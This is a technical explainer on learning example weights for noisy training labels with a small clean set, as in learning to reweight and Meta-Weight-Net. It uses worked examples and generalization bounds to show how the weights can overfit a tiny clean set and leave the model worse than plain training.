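# Overfitting to a tiny clean validation set when learning example weights for noisy training data

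## How a small clean set is used to weight noisy training examples

Example reweighting with a clean set is a way to train a neural network when some of the training labels are wrong. It uses a large set of examples with unchecked labels and a small *clean set* whose labels someone has checked. Each example in the large set gets an *example weight*, a number that multiplies its loss during training. The method chooses these weights by testing which examples improve the network's performance on the clean set. Papers also call the clean set the meta set, the validation set or the trusted set.

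The clean set has to represent the whole task. A set of thousands of examples can do this fairly well, but with only a few dozen, the weights can overfit to those examples. The network can then perform worse than the *no-correction baseline*, which is the same model trained on the same noisy data with equal weights.

Noisy labels are common because careful labelling costs money. Builders of large datasets often take labels from crowd workers, search engines, or the text surrounding a picture. Clothing1M, a standard benchmark, has a million pictures from shopping websites in 14 categories. Its labels come from the sellers' descriptions and contain many errors. The size of a "small" clean set varies widely in this literature. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, used about 7,000 correctly labelled pictures from Clothing1M. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight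 Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, used 1,000 clean images in one experiment, ten per class in another, and ten in total in a third.

Wrong labels do damage because training adjusts a network to match whatever labels it is given. A network has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss that measures how far its output is from the label. Training computes the gradient of the loss (the vector of its derivatives with respect to the parameters) and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, many thousands of times. Modern networks have so many parameters that they can fit labels unrelated to the inputs, so with enough steps they memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* that even modest noise can then harm performance on new data.

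A clean set provides a sample of what correct performance looks like, which can be used to decide whether high-loss training examples should get more weight or less. Without clean data, one could weight examples by their loss alone. A mislabelled picture tends to have a high loss, so one might give high-loss examples less weight. But Ren and colleagues point out that researchers working on class imbalance, where some classes have very few examples, give high-loss examples more weight, because the rare examples also have high loss. When a dataset is both noisy and imbalanced, the two rules contradict each other, and nothing in the training data shows which to follow.

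### Two nested objectives

Let the training set have $N$ examples, and write $f_i(\theta)$ for the loss of example $i$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. Ordinary training minimises the average of these losses. With example weights $w_i \ge 0$, training becomes

$$\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i(\theta).$$

The clean set has $M$ examples, with $M$ much smaller than $N$. Write $f^c_j(\theta)$ for the loss of clean example $j$. The average of these is the *clean loss*,

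$$G(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f^c_j(\theta),$$

and the best weights are those whose trained model has the lowest clean loss:

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w\ge 0}\; G\big(\theta^*(w)\big).$$

This is *bilevel optimisation*, one optimisation problem nested in another. The inner problem trains the model with given example weights, and the outer problem chooses those weights. In the outer problem, the clean labels affect the model only through the weights. Ren and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative because a negative weight would reward the model for getting an example wrong, which tends to make training unstable.

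An earlier version of the idea used far more clean data. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, called the task "data hyper-cleaning". They learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each of 5,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tuned the weights on 5,000 clean images, one for every weight. They found that test accuracy kept improving even when the procedure threw out some correctly labelled examples along with the mislabelled ones. Later work kept the objective but cut the clean set to a small fraction of that size.

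Solving the nested problem exactly is infeasible for a large network because every change to the example weights would require retraining the model from scratch. Later methods differ mainly in how they avoid this retraining.

### One training step of learning to reweight

Ren and colleagues' algorithm, usually called learning to reweight (L2RW), replaces full training with a single trial update. At each step it draws a batch of $n$ training examples and a batch of clean examples. When the clean set is tiny, the clean batch can be the whole set.

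The step begins with the *look-ahead step*. Give each training example in the batch a trial weight $\epsilon_i$, and write down where one update with those trial weights would take the model:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\theta_t-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\, g_i,\qquad g_i=\nabla f_i(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the current model, $\alpha$ is the learning rate (step size) and $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$. The trial weights all start at zero, so the look-ahead model starts out identical to the current one. The slope of the formula with respect to an example's trial weight gives how the model would shift if that example counted slightly more.

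Next comes the derivative of the clean loss at the look-ahead model with respect to each trial weight. This derivative is the *meta-gradient*, or hypergradient. If it is negative, more weight on the example would lower the clean loss. The algorithm takes one step of size $\eta$ down this slope:

$$u_i=-\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \epsilon_i}\,G\big(\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big)\Big|_{\epsilon=0}.$$

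It then sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that the weights in the batch add up to one:

$$\tilde w_i=\max(u_i,0),\qquad w_i=\frac{\tilde w_i}{\sum_j \tilde w_j}.$$

If every $\tilde w_i$ is zero, all the weights stay at zero and the batch contributes nothing. Finally, the algorithm goes back to the current model $\theta_t$ and makes the real update with the weights $w_i$. It then discards these weights and starts the next batch from zero, so an example's weight does not carry over from one step to the next.

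Without the rescaling, the sum of the weights would vary from batch to batch and change the effective learning rate. The rescaling also cancels the constant $\eta$, so $\eta$ needs no tuning. However, the rescaled weights show only how the examples in a batch compare with one another, not how strong the evidence is overall. If one example would slightly reduce the clean loss and all the others would increase it, that example gets weight 1.

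Ren and colleagues estimate that all this takes about three times as long as ordinary training. That is bearable for an image classifier.

### The alignment score

The meta-gradient has a simple form. By the chain rule, the derivative of the clean loss with respect to $\epsilon_i$ is the gradient of the clean loss times the rate at which the look-ahead model moves:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \epsilon_i}\,G\big(\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big)\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=\nabla G(\theta_t)\cdot\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\epsilon_i}=-\alpha\,\nabla G(\theta_t)\cdot g_i .$$

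So $u_i=\eta\alpha\,a_i$, where

$$a_i=\nabla G(\theta_t)\cdot g_i=\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla f^c_j(\theta_t)\Big)\cdot g_i .$$

The *alignment score* $a_i$ is the dot product of one training example's gradient with the average gradient on the clean set. It is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The score also depends on the gradients' lengths, so an example that the model fits badly, and which therefore has a long gradient, can have a high score with only moderate agreement in direction.

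For a plain layered network the score splits further. Let $z_{i,l}$ be the input that example $i$ sends into layer $l$, and $d_{i,l}$ the gradient of its loss with respect to that layer's output, with a superscript $c$ for clean examples. Then

$$a_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{l}\big(z^c_{j,l}\cdot z_{i,l}\big)\big(d^c_{j,l}\cdot d_{i,l}\big).$$

The first factor measures how similar the two examples look to the layer, and the second measures how similar the corrections produced by their labels are. For example, a picture of a dog labeled "cat" looks much like the dogs in the clean set, so the first factor is large. But its label produces the opposite correction to theirs, so the second factor is negative and the picture loses its weight. If a training picture resembles nothing in the clean set, its score is made up of weak similarities. The smaller the clean set, the more training pictures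 are scored this way.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the clean set has two examples, with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their average is $(0.8, 0.4)$. A batch has three training examples, with gradients $(1, 0.5)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The first scores $0.8\times 1+0.4\times 0.5=1.0$, the second $-0.8$ and the third $0.4$. Setting the negative score to zero and dividing each score by the new total, $1.4$, gives weights of 0.71, 0 and 0.29.

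Now change the second clean gradient to $(0.6, -0.8)$ and leave everything else as it was. The average becomes $(0.8, -0.4)$.

| Training gradient | Score with (0.8, 0.4) | Weight | Score with (0.8, −0.4) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.29 | −0.4 | 0 |

Changing one clean example reduces the third training example's share of the update from more than a quarter to zero, although neither the training example nor the model has changed. Whether it should be dropped depends on which of the two versions of the clean example is typical of the task, and two examples are too few to determine that.

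With a larger clean set, the same swap would barely change the weights. If 100 clean examples are split evenly between gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, changing one of the latter to $(0.6, -0.8)$ moves the average from $(0.8, 0.4)$ to $(0.8, 0.384)$, and the weights from 0.71 and 0.29 to 0.72 and 0.28. Each of the $M$ clean examples counts for $1/M$ of the average, so its effect on the weights shrinks as the set grows.

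### Meta-Weight-Net: one curve in place of free weights

Learning to reweight lets each example's weight vary freely. Shu and colleagues objected that free weights fluctuate during training and cannot carry over to other data. Their alternative, Meta-Weight-Net, computes every weight with one shared function $V(f_i;\Theta)$, whose only input is the example's current loss. The function is a *weighting network* with one hidden layer of 100 units and a sigmoid output, which keeps each weight between 0 and 1. It has about 300 parameters, denoted $\Theta$, and can approximate almost any continuous curve from loss to weight, including the rising curves that suit class imbalance and the falling ones that suit label noise.

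A training step has the same parts as before. The look-ahead step uses the weights that the weighting network currently gives:

$$\hat\theta(\Theta)=\theta_t-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V\big(f_i(\theta_t);\Theta\big)\,g_i .$$

The algorithm then moves $\Theta$ one step of size $\beta$ down the slope of the clean loss, recomputes the weights with the new $\Theta$, and makes the real update of the model. Written out by the chain rule, the change in $\Theta$ is

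$$\Theta_{t+1}=\Theta_t+\frac{\alpha\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\frac{\partial V\big(f_i(\theta_t);\Theta\big)}{\partial\Theta}.$$

The alignment score is again the coefficient of each term. Its clean gradient is now computed at the look-ahead model, which differs slightly from the current model because the weights in the trial update are no longer zero. Each example pushes the curve up at its own loss value if its score is positive and down if it is negative. Unlike the weights in learning to reweight, $\Theta$ persists from batch to batch, so the evidence accumulates.

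Because all examples share one curve that maps loss to weight, two examples with the same loss must receive the same weight. The clean set therefore cannot raise the weight of one training image alone, but the curve also cannot distinguish a mislabelled image from a correctly labelled but difficult one if their losses match. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (Du, Zhao and Li, 2026) criticises this design because the loss alone misses patterns in how the data are distributed, and it gives its own weighting network a richer description of each example.

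Sharing one weight curve across training examples doesn't remove the dependence on single clean examples either. Suppose the first two training examples in the case above have the same loss. Their effects on the weight at that loss add up to $1.0-0.8=+0.2$, so the weight rises. After the change to the second clean gradient, the sum is $0.6-0.8=-0.2$, and the weight falls.

Shu and colleagues obtained sensible curves. When 40% of the labels were wrong at random, the learned weight fell steadily as the loss rose. On Clothing1M the weight rose and then fell as the loss increased, which they interpreted as favouring informative borderline images while suppressing likely errors. They also tracked ten randomly chosen mislabelled images from CIFAR-10, another standard collection, of 50,000 small photographs. The weights of these images changed smoothly and settled down, whereas the weights from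 learning to reweight kept fluctuating. This is evidence that the weights are stable during training with one clean set of 1,000 images, but it doesn't show how much the curve would change with a different clean set or one of 30 images.

### The same mechanism in 2025 and 2026

Both algorithms are old for the field, but current work still builds on them. To analyse them, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues reduced both to a common form in which the weights persist between steps, stay between 0 and 1, and are updated by the same one-step look-ahead. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) revisited Meta-Weight-Net on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten clean images per class, and replaced the one-step approximation with one that accounts for the curvature of the loss. This made training steadier when the imbalance was extreme.

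Du, Zhao and Li used the method to select useful synthetic images for training classifiers. A straightforward version, with small batches and raw images as input to the weighting network, failed to beat training without selection. In their formulation, they divide the weights by their sum before differentiating, so a weight rises only if the example's alignment score exceeds the weighted average score $\bar a$ of its batch. In the three-gradient case with equal starting weights, $\bar a$ is 0.2 with the original clean set and $-0.2$ with the altered one. The third example's weight therefore rises with the original set ($0.4>0.2$) and falls with the altered one ($-0.4<-0.2$), as it does under the rule of Ren and colleagues.

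Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, use the same pair of nested objectives to select training text for language models, and trace the approach to Ren and colleagues and Shu and colleagues. The look-ahead step is demanding at this scale because even a single trial update requires three backward passes (the computation that yields gradients) through the language model for each change to the weights. One group that Du and colleagues cite looked eight steps ahead using 64 of Google's specialised TPU chips. Newer methods, such as ScaleBiO and SEAL, drop the look-ahead and turn the inner problem into a penalty term, which reduces the computation to two passes or one, though SEAL loses some performance.

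People who compare two chatbot answers and say which is better also produce noisy labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) adapts Meta-Weight-Net's weighting to these judgements. *CleanRM* (2026) addresses the training of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, when noisy feedback is plentiful and clean labels are few. Expert judgements are expensive, so it is still tempting to use a very small clean set.

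### What the convergence results guarantee

Both founding papers come with proofs that the procedure converges. The argument of Ren and colleagues is short enough to follow. Leave out the rescaling, so that the real update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(a_i,0)\,g_i .$$

To a first approximation, this changes the clean loss by the dot product of $\nabla G(\theta_t)$ with the step, which is

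$$-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(a_i,0)^2 .$$

The approximate change in the clean loss is minus a sum of squares, so it is never positive. If the clean loss is smooth, the training gradients are bounded in length and the learning rate is small enough, the approximation error cannot outweigh this term. The clean loss therefore never rises, whatever the order of the training batches (their Lemma 1).

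The second half of the lemma concerns where the descent ends. Ren and colleagues assume that the clean examples also belong to the training set. If $\nabla G$ is not zero, then

$$0<\|\nabla G\|^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla G\cdot\nabla f^c_j ,$$

so at least one clean example has a positive alignment score, and sooner or later a batch will include it and lower the clean loss. Expected progress therefore stops only at a critical point, where the gradient of the clean loss is zero. Theorem 2 adds a rate: within $T$ steps, the smallest expected value of $\|\nabla G\|^2$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt T$. Shu and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for the gradient of the clean loss with respect to $\Theta$, and also show that the gradient of the weighted training loss tends to zero.

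The proof covers unscaled weights, but the algorithm rescales them to add up to one. Rescaled steps do not shrink as the scores shrink, so near a critical point they can overshoot and increase the clean loss. The proof also bounds the squared length of a sum of $n$ vectors by the sum of their squared lengths, which generally needs an extra factor of $n$. Correcting this makes the safe learning rate $n$ times smaller than the lemma states, and the conclusion then holds for unscaled weights.

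Even if the proof were perfect, it would be limited because every quantity in it refers to the same $M$ clean examples. It doesn't assume that their labels are correct, that they represent the task, or that there is more than one of them, so it holds equally well for a clean set with a single image or one whose labels are all wrong. It also doesn't require the noisy data to contribute anything, since the progress it guarantees can come entirely from the clean examples inside the training set. A model that memorised thirty clean images and learned nothing else would have reached a critical point of the clean loss, which would satisfy the theorem's conclusion.

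Ren and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They remark that training a network directly on a small clean set would overfit badly, and argue that their method differs because it draws on the much larger training set. The argument has some merit because, apart from clean examples that are also in the training batches, the clean labels can only raise or lower the weights of other examples, which is a weaker influence than a direct gradient. But the argument is informal, and it explains why the method might do better than direct training without showing that it does well. In their experiment with ten clean images, the same ten were used repeatedly to set the weights over 8,000 training steps.

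### Meta-overfitting

What the theorems leave out is the difference between two losses. One is the clean loss $G(\theta)$, an average over the $M$ clean examples in hand. The other is the expected loss $R(\theta)$ on fresh examples from the same source, also correctly labelled. For the model $\hat\theta$ that comes out of training, the difference is

$$R(\hat\theta)-G(\hat\theta).$$

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, study the expected value of this gap over random draws of the data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, use the same definition for a wider range of algorithms. The gap is caused by *meta-overfitting*, in which the procedure learns weights that lower the loss on the particular clean examples but not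 on new ones. Some gap is normal when anyone tunes a model on a finite sample. It becomes harmful when the loss on new data rises as the clean loss keeps falling, which Bao and colleagues observed in a reweighting experiment with 200 clean digits.

The definition assumes that fresh examples come from the same distribution as the clean set. If the clean set contains only easy pictures, the learned weights will be higher for easy pictures, and adding more of them will not correct this sampling bias. Meta-overfitting also occurs with unbiased samples when they are small.

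Overfitting to wrong labels is different from overfitting to the clean set, although both lead to poor test accuracy. It happens in the inner problem, when the model fits the false training labels along with the correct ones. Its training loss falls while its performance on correctly labelled data gets worse. Example weights are meant to prevent this, and they do so most reliably when mislabelled examples get zero weight. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues cite a result by Zhai and colleagues (2022) that applies to networks large enough to fit every training label. If all the weights settle at positive values, a broad class of reweighting schemes may bring no improvement over equal weights, because such a network eventually fits even the mislabelled examples with small weights, though more slowly.

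Meta-overfitting happens in the outer problem. The weights may remove most of the false labels and still give too much weight to training examples that happen to suit the clean ones. This is harder to detect than a model memorising wrong labels. When a model starts to memorise them, its loss on an untouched clean set usually rises, and the alignment scores can respond to that. When the weights overfit the clean set, the loss on that set keeps falling, and the algorithm uses no other measure to evaluate the weights. Detecting the problem requires more correctly labelled examples that were not used to set the weights, and a practitioner with thirty clean labels has few to spare.

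## How the weights come to fit the particular clean examples

Example weights can easily fit a tiny clean set without improving the model. Some of the many possible weightings of the training data score well on the clean examples by luck. An optimiser can also adjust the weights until they suit every clean example, because the weights far outnumber the clean examples. If the clean examples are also in the training set, the alignment score favours them over other training examples that are just as useful.

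### Selection by chance

Suppose someone tries 1,000 random weightings, trains a model with each, and keeps the model that does best on twenty clean examples. If every model has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, each model gets all twenty right with probability $0.8^{20}=0.0115$. About 11 or 12 of the 1,000 models will therefore have a perfect score, and the model that is kept will look 20 percentage points more accurate than it is.

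Luck matters less as the clean set grows. The best of the 1,000 models typically gets about 92% right with 100 clean examples and about 84% with 1,000.

When all the models are equally good, picking one with a lucky score only gives a false impression of its accuracy. When they differ, it can also lead us to pick a worse model. If we add one model with a true accuracy of 90%, it gets all twenty examples right with probability $0.9^{20}=0.12$, so 88% of the time it scores below the worse models that got perfect scores by luck. Even with a perfect score, it only ties with about a dozen of them.

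Bao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a search tries $T$ settings and keeps the one with the lowest loss on $M$ clean examples, the expected gap between true loss and clean loss is at most

$$s\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{2M}},$$

where $s$ is the range of the loss. For error rates $s=1$, so 1,000 settings and twenty clean examples give a bound of 0.42, about twice the actual gap of 0.20 in the example above. With 1,000 clean examples the bound is 0.06. The number of settings has a weak effect: trying 10,000 instead of 1,000 only raises the bound for twenty examples from 0.42 to 0.48.

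The methods in the previous section follow the gradient of the clean loss, so they find weightings that suit the clean examples much faster than random search does. When Bao and colleagues ran both kinds of search on mislabelled digits, random search did not overfit, but its clean loss stayed well above what gradient-based tuning reached.

### More weights than clean examples

A small training step with weights $w_i$ changes the loss on clean example $j$ by approximately

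$$-\alpha\sum_{i} w_i\,\big(\nabla f^c_j\cdot g_i\big).$$

To lower each of the $M$ clean losses by a chosen amount, the weights must satisfy $M$ equations of this kind. The reweighting experiment of Bao and colleagues had 2,000 weights and 200 clean digits, which gives 200 equations in 2,000 unknowns. If we ignore the requirement that weights be non-negative, any solution belongs to a family with at least 1,800 dimensions. All solutions in the family give the same clean loss, though some may remove the wrong labels while others only fit those 200 digits.

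The number of adjustable quantities can be put into the same terms as selection by chance. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) treats the models that $k$ tuned quantities can produce as a $k$-dimensional set, which the tuning procedure searches with the validation data. As a rough calculation, divide the range of each quantity into ten steps. This gives $10^k$ settings, and putting $T=10^k$ into the bound for random search gives

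$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 10}{2M}}.$$

For one tuned quantity and twenty clean examples, this is 0.24. With the same twenty examples and 300 tuned quantities, roughly the number of parameters in Meta-Weight-Net's weighting network, it is 4.2, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With 1,000 clean examples, it is still 0.59. Counting a weighting network's parameters therefore gives no assurance that it won't overfit, though these figures don't prove that it does.

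Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) tested an extreme case of this freedom in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*. They trained image classifiers on 50 pictures from CIFAR-10 and used another 50 to tune a separate weight-decay coefficient for every parameter. Each coefficient sets how strongly training pulls its parameter towards zero. The image network AlexNet had more than 50 million of them. The tuned networks classified all 50 validation pictures correctly, but their accuracy on new pictures was much lower. Similarly, when they tuned 13 million coefficients for a language model on ten validation sequences, the loss on those sequences fell almost to zero.

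Example weights are less flexible than per-parameter weight-decay coefficients. With 50 training pictures there would be only 50 weights, and each could only strengthen or weaken the influence of a whole picture, whereas a weight-decay coefficient acts on a single parameter. So the experiment shows that gradient-based tuning can fit a small validation set perfectly if the values being tuned are flexible enough, but it doesn't show that example weights are.

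Having many tuned quantities isn't harmful in itself, either. Lorraine and colleagues also tuned a language model on the full Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and compared tuning 7 quantities with tuning about 1.7 million. The larger number lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 69.22 to 68.18 on the validation text and from 66.40 to 66.14 on the test text. About a quarter of the improvement therefore carried over to new text. Their tests with handwritten digits help explain the difference. With a single weight-decay coefficient, setting aside the usual 10% of the data for validation worked well. With one coefficient per parameter, the best share for validation was much larger.

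### Clean examples inside the training set

If the training set doesn't already contain the clean examples, as their convergence proof assumes, Ren and colleagues recommend adding them. When clean example $k$ comes up in a training batch, its alignment score is

$$a_k=\frac{1}{M}\|\nabla f^c_k\|^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\neq k}\nabla f^c_j\cdot\nabla f^c_k .$$

The first term is the agreement of the example's gradient with itself. It is never negative, and for a gradient of a given length, it is 100 times larger with $M=10$ than with $M=1{,}000$.

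Suppose that all gradients have length 1 and that the gradients of any two correctly labelled examples have a dot product of 0.05. An ordinary training example with a correct label then scores 0.05. If the clean set has ten members, each of them scores $0.1+0.9\times 0.05=0.145$, almost three times as much. If it has 1,000 members, each scores 0.051, almost the same as the ordinary example.

The extra score depends on the square of the gradient's length, so it is largest for the clean examples that the model fits worst. These may be unusual pictures, or pictures whose labels are wrong despite the checking. The higher weight makes the model fit them better, and the clean loss falls.

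How much this matters depends on how often the clean examples appear in training batches. In a training set of 45,000 pictures with batches of 100, a given picture appears about once in 450 steps. With ten clean pictures, one would appear about every 45 steps, and tripling its weight would change little over a whole run. The effect is greater when the training set is small. It is also greater when few other examples in the batch have positive scores, because the rescaling then gives the clean example most of the weight. The effect fades once the model fits the clean example, because the gradient shrinks.

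Leaving the clean examples out of the training set removes the squared term, but a training picture that is nearly identical to a clean one gets almost the same advantage. Such near-duplicates are common in pictures collected from shopping websites, where sellers often reuse photographs.

### A case in which correction does harm

Weights that partly fit the particular clean examples may still remove enough wrong labels to be worthwhile. A small made-up case shows when they do more harm than good. The model is a single constant $c$, the true value is 1, and the training set contains a correct 1 and a corrupted 3. With equal weights, the best fit is $c=2$, and its squared error from the true value is $(2-1)^2=1$.

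Now give the correct value weight $w$ and the corrupted value weight $1-w$. The fit becomes

$$c=w\cdot 1+(1-w)\cdot 3=3-2w,$$

which can lie anywhere between 1 and 3. The clean set has $M$ values that are correct on average but vary around 1, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. The clean loss is lowest when $c$ equals the mean of these values, or comes as close to it as the range from 1 to 3 allows.

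The mean of the clean values misses the truth by a random amount $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma_M=4/\sqrt M$. Half the time $z$ is negative. All the weight then goes to the correct value, and the error is 0. If $z$ is greater than 2, all the weight goes to the corrupted value, and the error is 4. In between, the model copies the mean of the clean values, and its error is $z^2$. With $r=2/\sigma_M$, and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, the average error is

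$$\sigma_M^2\Big[\Phi(r)-\tfrac12-r\,\varphi(r)\Big]+4\big[1-\Phi(r)\big].$$

For $M=4$, both $\sigma_M/2$ and $r$ equal 1, and the formula gives $4\times(0.841-0.5-0.242)+4\times 0.159=1.03$.

| Clean values | Chance that the corrupted value gets all the weight | Average squared error | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.48 | 1 |
| 4 | 16% | 1.03 | 1 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.94 | 1 |
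| 20 | 1.3% | 0.38 | 1 |

With four or fewer clean values, learning the weights is worse on average than doing nothing. Since the clean values are unbiased and the procedure always finds the best possible weights for them, the harm comes entirely from the small sample.

The break-even point depends on how much the clean values vary and how far the corrupted value is from the truth. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single clean value and $\Delta$ is the distance between the two training values, the errors are equal at about

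$$M=1.08\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

This is 4.3 for $\sigma=4$ and $\Delta=2$. Doubling the standard deviation or halving the distance raises it to about 17. Small errors in the training data therefore take more clean examples to correct than large ones do.

A clean set that is large enough for very noisy data can be too small for data that need little correction. With three correct values and one corrupted value, equal weights already give $c=1.5$ and an error of only 0.25, and learned weights need 32 clean values to beat that. In Ren and colleagues' experiments with photographs, their method did slightly worse than the no-correction baseline when none of the training labels were wrong. They attributed this to tuning on a small subset of the data.

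### How the gap depends on the clean set and the number of steps

For gradient-based tuning, Bao and colleagues bound the gap between true loss and clean loss in terms of how much any single clean example matters. They compare two runs of the whole procedure whose clean sets differ in one example. If the expected loss on any test example differs by at most $b$ between the runs, the expected gap is also at most $b$. A clean example and a fresh one from the same source are interchangeable until the procedure uses one of them to tune the weights, so if swapping them makes little difference, the loss on the clean set must be close to the loss on fresh data.

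The next step is to find how far apart the two runs can drift. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between their weights after $t$ weight updates, where each update uses one clean example picked at random. With probability $1/M$ it picks the example that differs, which can push the runs apart. Otherwise both runs use the same example, but any existing distance between them may still grow. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Bounds of Uniform Stability in Gradient-Based Bilevel Algorithms for Hyperparameter Optimization*, write this as

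$$\mathbb E[\delta_t]\le\Big[1+\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\eta_t\gamma\Big]\,\mathbb E[\delta_{t-1}]+\frac{2\eta_t L}{M}.$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size for the weights, $L$ limits how fast the clean loss can change as the weights change, and $\gamma$ limits how fast the slope of that loss can change. The last term is the new difference each update adds, and it is proportional to $1/M$. The factor in brackets makes earlier differences grow.

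If the step size shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$, the bound after $T$ weight updates is of the order

$$\frac{T^{\kappa}}{M},$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. A larger clean set therefore lowers the bound and a longer run raises it. Take $\kappa=\tfrac12$ as an example. Cutting the clean set from 1,000 examples to 30 makes the bound about 33 times larger. To make up for that by stopping earlier, one would have to cut the number of weight updates by a factor of about 1,100, for instance from 100,000 to 90. So few updates may not be enough to learn useful weights.

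The number of model updates between updates to the example weights also matters. Bao and colleagues restart the model before each weight update and train it for $K$ steps. Both $L$ and $\gamma$ can grow exponentially with $K$, because a small change in the weights has more steps in which to alter the model.

Their experiments with digits agree with the direction of these results. Half of the 2,000 training labels were wrong, and the model was a small network with one hidden layer. The overfitting already described came in long runs with many model updates, while very short runs underfitted the clean digits. With a lower learning rate for the model, overfitting still appeared, but after more model updates. When there were fewer quantities to tune, random search reached about the same clean loss as gradient-based tuning but a better test loss, so the worse test loss of gradient-based tuning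 was not merely the result of pushing the clean loss lower.

The theory requires step sizes that shrink like $1/t$, which practitioners rarely use. With a constant step size, the differences between the two runs compound, and the bound grows exponentially with $T$. Wang and colleagues constructed a simple quadratic problem in which the two runs drift apart as fast as the bound allows, or nearly as fast when the step size shrinks, so no proof that relies on this worst-case form of stability can do substantially better. But their problem is an artificial worst case, and the gap on real data may be much smaller.

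Learning to reweight and Meta-Weight-Net also never restart the model. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) gives bounds for procedures that update the model and the outer variables continuously. Zhang, Chen and colleagues bound such procedures using a weaker notion of stability, which averages over the clean examples instead of taking the worst one. For neural networks, their bound falls roughly as $1/M$. It grows as a power of the number of weight updates if the model takes one step between updates, and exponentially if it takes several.

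Zhang, Chen and colleagues also repeated the digit experiment with 2,000 clean digits, the same number as in the training set. Test error still began to rise after about 3,000 weight updates, with 32 model updates between each, so even a clean set as large as the training set doesn't prevent overfitting if the run is long enough. In a separate test with one model update between weight updates, they reduced the clean set to 500 digits, and error rose on both the test digits and the clean digits. Overfitting alone would have lowered the error on the clean digits, so the smaller clean set must also have made the tuning less effective.

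A result from 2026 approaches the problem from the other end. Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, study the error in a single meta-gradient and offer it as an explanation for overfitting to the validation set. They show that the part of the error caused by the random choice of data has a variance of at most

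$$2B^2\left[\frac{1}{N}\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\Big)^2+\frac1M\right],$$

where $B$ and $\lambda$ limit how fast the losses and their gradients can change, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the training loss curves upwards. The number of training steps doesn't appear. Adding more training data shrinks only the first term, so the bound can't fall below $2B^2/M$ however much noisy data there is. The proof needs a training loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have, and it assumes that the training and validation data come from the same source. Mislabelled training data break that assumption.

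None of these bounds falls faster than about $1/M$, and none gives a usable number for a network with twenty clean examples. Their constants are unknown for real networks and often appear as exponents. The bounds are useful because they show which changes make overfitting more likely.

### What the model keeps from earlier weights

If training never restarts, a model can learn more from the clean set than the number of weights at any one moment suggests, because it also keeps the effects of all earlier weights. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* using dataset distillation, which means learning a tiny artificial training set so that a model trained on it performs well on a large real one.

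In one experiment, researchers learned a single artificial image and its label to stand in for 10,000 handwritten digits. The label could be a mixture of all ten classes. The model trained only on this image and label, and the 10,000 digits were used only to adjust them. One would expect this to limit what the model could learn, since a single image can't hold much information about ten different digits.

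The model reached 30.7% accuracy on the 10,000 digits when the researchers restarted it each time the image changed, and 90.8% when they let it continue from where it was. When they trained a new model from scratch on the final image from the second run, it reached only 12.9%, little better than guessing. The second model had learned from the whole sequence, in which the label shifted from class to class, and almost none of the information was in the final image.

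Vicol and colleagues explain this geometrically. A large model has many parameter settings that fit a given artificial image perfectly. If training restarts, the model moves from its starting point to the nearest of these settings and retains nothing from the previous image. If training continues, it moves from its current settings to the nearest ones that fit the new image, so it stays close to settings that fit the earlier images. Repeating this brings it towards settings that fit all the images at once.

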